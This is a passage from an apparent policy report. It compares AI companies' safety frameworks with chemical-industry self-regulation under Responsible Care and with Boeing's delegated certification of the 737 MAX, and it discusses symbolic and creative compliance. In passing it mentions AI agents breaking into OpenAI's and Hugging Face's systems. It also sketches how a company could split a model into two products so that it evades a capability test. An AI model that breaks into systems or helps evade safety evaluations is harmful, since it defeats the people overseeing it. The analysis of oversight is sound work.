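The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably by producing less waste in the first place, but it didn't specify how large the reduction had to be. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

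Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. According to an association publication, firms could "move at the pace that's right for them". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

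Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes an experiment in which a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. When campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

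Cunningham's Australian study *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified collective action problems in the programme. A firm that did nothing still benefited from any improvement in the industry's reputation and saved the cost of the work.

### Members' pollution

People had reason to expect the code to work anyway. Chief executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, staff might start to see pollution as their responsibility, and firms could learn useful techniques at the association's workshops. But dirty firms might join just to look clean, or firms might relax their efforts once membership relieved the pressure on them.

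King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the government's Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. They first had to make different chemicals comparable, so they weighted each by its toxicity:

$$E = \sum_c w_c\, e_c$$

Here *e*<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of a chemical that a plant released in a year. The weight *w*<sub>c</sub> is 1 divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that triggers an emergency response. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 2 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 2 + 1 = 3.

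They then predicted each plant's score from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. Without this adjustment, a plant making synthetic fibres would look worse than one making industrial gases because of its product, even if its managers ran it well.

The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation.

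King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms that researchers can't observe. The estimated gap grew to 0.070, but the uncertainty almost tripled because few firms changed status, and the result was no longer statistically significant. So the study gives weak evidence that membership made firms worse and somewhat stronger evidence that it didn't make them improve faster.

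In another comparison, of the years before and after the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points and members' by only 1.7. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' and communities' attention to firms that hadn't joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

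The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Firms chose whether to join, which is the main difficulty in all this research. A simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if firms struggling to cut pollution joined to get help, and better than it was if firms that were about to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

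Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. They explain the idea in an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. Suppose Dow Chemical faces pressure from regulators over a plant in New Jersey. That makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If plants that became members for such reasons pollute more or less than other plants, the programme is a plausible cause. (The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner technique in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana, so they tested for signs of that.)

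A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

The exact figure is uncertain. In the earlier version, with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mostly found no difference in pollution relative to plant size, and only some of their calculations showed an increase, of 7–9%. The size of the harm seems to depend on the data and the method, but neither version found that the programme made the average member plant cleaner.

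### Members' accidents

The same economists got a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, lists 304 such accidents.

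Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at non-member plants. But firms with more dangerous plants might have been more likely to join, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed a reason for joining that was unrelated to accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that a strict air pollution law already required it to cut. A firm that had to make those cuts anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment for making them, such as incinerators for waste gas, does little to prevent falls or explosions.

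Their model then estimated how many accidents member plants would have had outside the programme.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Outside the programme | In the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The 69% reduction in the first row would be impressive for any safety policy, but there are reasons to doubt its size. The first two reductions are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the one for fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level. The accidents in the second row are also a subset of those in the first, so there can't be 6.70 of them among 4.31. The economists estimated each row separately, so the mismatch isn't an arithmetical error, but it shows how imprecise the estimates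 are.

A different method, which pairs each member plant with a similar non-member, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is still worth having. With 1,037 member plants and average property damage of $26 million per accident, it comes to about $180 million a year. (This assumes that all those plants were members every year, which is generous.)

The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme helped only its early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

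### Why one code could have both effects

If both sets of findings are right, the same firms became safer but no cleaner under the same code, which carried no penalties. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits of each improvement to the firm.

An accident is expensive for the firm that has it because it damages the plant, raises insurance costs and can lead to lawsuits. Attention is often enough to prevent one, for example when someone fits a guard to a machine or notices that pressure is building up. Responsible Care directed attention to safety by requiring chief executives to sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and by requiring plants to audit themselves. Workers cooperated because they were the ones likely to get hurt.

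Cutting toxic emissions usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a firm could legally keep releasing them, and the people who breathed them were mostly not its employees or customers. A firm had little to gain from interpreting "ongoing reduction" honestly, and the wording allowed an interpretation that cost less to meet.

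A voluntary code can therefore help firms do what is in their interest but they have neglected. The loose wording mattered much less for accidents because firms had their own reasons to take the safety codes seriously.

### Compulsory certification

By 2002, the association had accepted that the programme needed to change. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that government rules by then covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer distinguished a firm from its competitors. The association replaced the old codes with a management system and required members to have it certified by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to be certified by the end of 2007 and recertified every three years.

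Many critics had wanted this remedy. King and Lenox had argued that such programmes need "informed outsiders" who can penalise members that don't do the work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance, and that research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

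Later studies found little sign that certification reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after certification, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

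Certification may have had an effect that these results missed. Serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could go undetected, and the membership data were incomplete. The association refused repeated requests for its records, so Li and colleagues had to assume that firms that were members in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout.

The most likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. Firms chose their own goals, so an auditor could certify a company that had set an easy target and carefully documented meeting it.

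Certification has had better results elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies which found that facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than others did. Responsible Care's certification was modelled on that standard. One possible reason for the difference is that facilities chose to seek ISO 14001 certification, while Responsible Care members had to accept certification or leave.

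### When firms follow through

Responsible Care offers little evidence about what government inspectors add, because its members and non-members faced much the same regulation. Short and Toffel (2010) studied that question in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal scheme in which companies look for their own violations and report them to the regulator, usually in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel measured whether these facilities then improved their compliance.

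Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were also significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least effective at the facilities that most needed to improve.

Inspections helped and threats didn't, perhaps because inspections continue after a plant manager signs the pledge. A manager who signs the week after a threatening letter may mainly want the regulator to go away, and signing is enough to achieve that. Regular inspections also reassure the manager that competitors aren't saving money by cheating. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a firm's willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

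This qualifies King and Lenox's call for sanctions. They contrast Responsible Care with a success, the nuclear power industry's own safety body. That body twice gave its assessments of a plant to the government regulator, which shut one plant down. Plants always faced a possible penalty, but it depended on how they performed, not on whether their owners had signed a commitment.

### Symbolic and creative compliance

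Firms that adopt the outward form of a rule without changing their conduct are complying symbolically. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of American civil rights law by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, showed how vague law encourages this. Congress had banned discrimination at work without specifying in detail how employers should comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which were easy for outsiders to see.

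An employer can set up a grievance office that hears every complaint and upholds almost none, then point to the office as proof of good faith. The office's existence is little evidence of whether managers discriminate. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers' interpretation of an ambiguous law helped determine what it meant.

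King and Lenox note that a chemical firm facing a claim for environmental damage could cite its membership in Responsible Care to show that it had followed accepted practice. If courts likewise came to treat an AI company's published safety framework as proof of reasonable care, the company's own reading of words such as "appropriate" would have legal force, even if that reading required very little.

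Precise wording doesn't solve the problem, because firms can also evade exact rules. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call this creative compliance, which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Their best-known examples are from British accounting. A company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its group accounts, and the law of the 1980s defined a subsidiary mainly by whether the parent held more than half the shares or controlled who sat on the board. Companies therefore set up businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, and moved debt into them. This made the companies look healthier to investors than they were, without breaking the rule.

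Larkfield could do the same with its rule about 30-step break-ins. It could sell L4 as two products, one that can complete the first 15 steps and another that can complete the rest. Neither would finish a break-in during testing, but a criminal could buy both and use them together to complete all 30 steps.

A vague rule lets a company decide what compliance means, but making the rule precise shows the company exactly what to work around. British accounting reform moved towards judging an arrangement by its substance as well as its legal form. That helps only if an informed outsider, rather than the company, judges the substance.

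### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in several ways that seem to have mattered. AI companies also set their own targets and assess their own progress. No company lost anything comparable to membership for missing the Seoul deadline to publish a framework. Some new outside checks also look like the chemical industry's certification, such as the yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedural commitments.

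The difference between accidents and pollution may carry over to AI. If thieves copy a model's weights, or its agents damage the company's own systems, the company suffers directly. If a customer uses the model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people. One would expect voluntary promises to do more about the first kind of danger than the second. OpenAI's costly new monitoring after the July break-in fits this, since the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. But lawsuits and bad publicity can make harm to outsiders expensive for the company too.

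The comparison is weaker on measurement. American law required chemical plants to report their emissions in pounds, so King and Lenox could add them up. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI has no comparable unit. King and Lenox also had ten years of figures from before and after the programme began. A chemical plant in 1996 was still recognisably the same plant as in 1987, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

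The chemical studies compared around 150 members with more than a thousand firms outside the programme. It would also be hard to study AI companies this way. Only twelve published frameworks after Seoul, and they include nearly all the developers of the most capable models, so there are hardly any others to compare them with.

Self-regulation could be easier in an industry with few companies, since each can watch the others and has more to lose if the whole group is disgraced. The nuclear operators were also a small group, but regulation had reduced competition among them, and a government inspector backed up the industry's own. Frontier AI companies compete hard, and in the United States they have no such government inspector.

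Even the good results on accidents apply only partly to AI. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted events that killed one person or put three in hospital, which were common enough to analyse. None of the studies could test whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, because disasters on that scale are too rare. AI companies wrote their frameworks mainly for catastrophes, so a good record on ordinary incidents would not show whether the frameworks make catastrophes less likely.

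A record of ordinary incidents would still be useful if it named the companies. Researchers studying the chemical industry could match each accident and release to a plant, its owner and whether the owner was a member. Researchers won't be able to do this with California's anonymised reports on AI safety incidents.

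## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer certifying its own design

Investigators can often trace an air crash to particular design decisions, and sometimes to emails discussing them, so it is possible to show how a company's reading of a safety rule led to people being harmed. American aviation rules are binding, and a regulator has to approve every new airliner. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety approval on the regulator's behalf.

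### Delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it enters service in the United States. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. But the law lets the FAA delegate much of its role to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's staff. At the time of the MAX, the Boeing employees who did this work were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they checked Boeing's designs.

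The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and most other countries' aviation authorities do the same. The engineers who built a flight-control system know more about it than an official who first learns about it from documents. Without delegation, the FAA would need a much larger staff, and manufacturers would wait longer for decisions. The FAA is meant to delegate the approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and review new or safety-critical ones itself.

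The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's delegation staff numbered about 1,500. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, including 24 engineers.

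### MCAS and the rule on changed designs

In 2011, Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and decided to update the 737, which dated from 1967, because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The larger engines didn't fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The controls also felt too slack in one of the manoeuvres the FAA requires.

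Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Because the MAX was a version of an existing aircraft, Boeing had to recheck only the parts it had changed and the "areas affected by the change". The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and nothing in the new design affected it, so Boeing didn't have to recheck it, even though it affected the new software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to the MAX, but that those rules "leave much room for interpretation" and don't clearly define words such as "affect" and "substantial". It recommended extending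 the recheck requirement to anything that affects a change.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff noted that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative had told the FAA why.

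### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Aviation engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing's analysis included an MCAS failure in the hazardous class, where the probability can be no more than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

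$$P(\text{failure}) \times 10^{-3} \le 10^{-7}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad P(\text{failure}) \le 10^{-4}$$

The system could therefore fail a thousand times more often than the target rate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this approach non-standard. In its view, the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance meant for choosing which flight tests to run.

Boeing's case also relied on pilots correcting a false activation within four seconds. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow about one second to notice a fault and three more before reacting, and manufacturers had come to treat this as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could overcome. In ten seconds it would move the stabiliser 2.7 degrees, unless a software limit stopped it first.

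The reviewers found no studies supporting the four-second response time, and the three-second part of it dated back to at least 1968. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events they expected.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the test result in six versions of an internal Boeing document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to.

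### The 2016 redesign

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where test flights had shown poor handling close to a stall, and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The programme's chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator result existed.

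Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

People inside Boeing asked the right questions about MCAS. In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

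Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but the details were scattered across many documents and went to separate groups. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but a reviewer who saw the single sensor, the added power and the simulator result together would have had good reason to object.

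### A million dollars an aircraft

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011, it agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on that contract alone.

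Keeping two versions of an aircraft alike can be reasonable, because pilots who move between them have fewer differences to remember. But Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training also discouraged it from adding safety features that might have required such training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing's managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly for this reason. The FAA accepted computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours. In 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of a simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and he later talked an airline out of using simulators voluntarily.

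### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the cutoff switches. The next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

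The first of these flights partly supports Boeing's belief that pilots could handle the fault, but the pilots needed an extra person to work out what was happening.

In early November, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on handling an uncontrolled stabiliser, after deleting a mention of MCAS from the draft. Boeing described MCAS to its customers a few days later. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

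The best defence of that decision is that the 15 crashes would be spread over decades. If the fleet flew for 30 years, the expected number in any five months would be

$$\frac{15}{30} \times \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.2$$

The true figure for those months was probably lower because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. Even so, it is a very high risk to accept for an airliner.

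On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Permitted readings, concealment and error

| Decision | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the old sensor out of the recheck | Permitted reading | The rule covered only changes and what they affected |
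| Assuming a four-second response | Permitted reading | It came from FAA guidance, though nobody had tested it on airline pilots |
| Using the 1-in-1,000 factor | Stretched reading | Boeing borrowed it from guidance with another purpose |
| Presenting MCAS as part of Speed Trim | Stretched reading, close to concealment | Boeing chose the label partly to reduce scrutiny |
| Withholding the ten-second result | Concealment | No rule required disclosure |
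| Asking to drop MCAS from the manual without mentioning the redesign | Concealment | The FAA approved the request without a key fact |
| Delivering aircraft with a warning that didn't work | Breach and concealment | The warning was part of the approved design |
| Relying on one sensor, with repeated activation | Engineering error | One faulty part could keep pushing the nose down |
| Not repeating the failure analysis in 2016 | Engineering error | Boeing had made the system more powerful |

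The warning in the seventh row should have alerted pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned a fix for 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA said that the aircraft could have met safety regulations without the warning, but that Boeing had to supply it once it was in the approved design.

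Engineering errors caused the dives. The FAA's own review (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power of MCAS over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The permitted interpretations of the rules let those errors through certification, and the concealment removed chances to catch them. Concealment explains less about the second crash, because by then Boeing had told airlines that MCAS existed.

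Some interpretations of the rules that seemed permissible may not have been. The Joint Authorities Technical Review couldn't rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a system for identifying or preventing a stall, in which case their vulnerability to a single failure would conflict with accepted guidance. By contrast, when Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations, the House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulations inadequate. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The international reviewers were less accusatory but agreed with much of the report's account of MCAS.

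### The defence of delegation and the 2020 law

Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. The FAA delegated heavily throughout that time, which is evidence against the idea that delegation is reckless. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. Boeing's representatives showed the expertise that delegation is supposed to supply by spotting the sensor problem before anyone died. But Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle such questions internally first, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

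The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic control as well as certification. It also covers only American airlines, so it excludes the 346 deaths. Keeping decisions inside the FAA wouldn't have guaranteed better decisions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787.

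When Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, it still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, but it added disclosure and oversight requirements. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and company managers may not interfere with their work. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

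The act barred the FAA, after a deadline of December 2022, from certifying any airliner that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

### Comparison with AI

Aviation had agreed hazard classes, independent accident investigators and a regulator that could ground a fleet. AI companies set their own danger thresholds and judge whether their models reach them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could examine only the dates OpenAI chose, and SB 53 doesn't let California take a model out of use. But Boeing based MCAS's hazard class on an unsupported assumption about pilots, so an agreed scale for AI would also need someone independent to check the assumptions behind each rating. Accident investigators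 could start only after people had died, and the FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time between the two crashes but didn't. The FAA also had a legal right to inspect Boeing's work, which outside evaluators in AI companies mostly lack, but it didn't know which documents to ask for.
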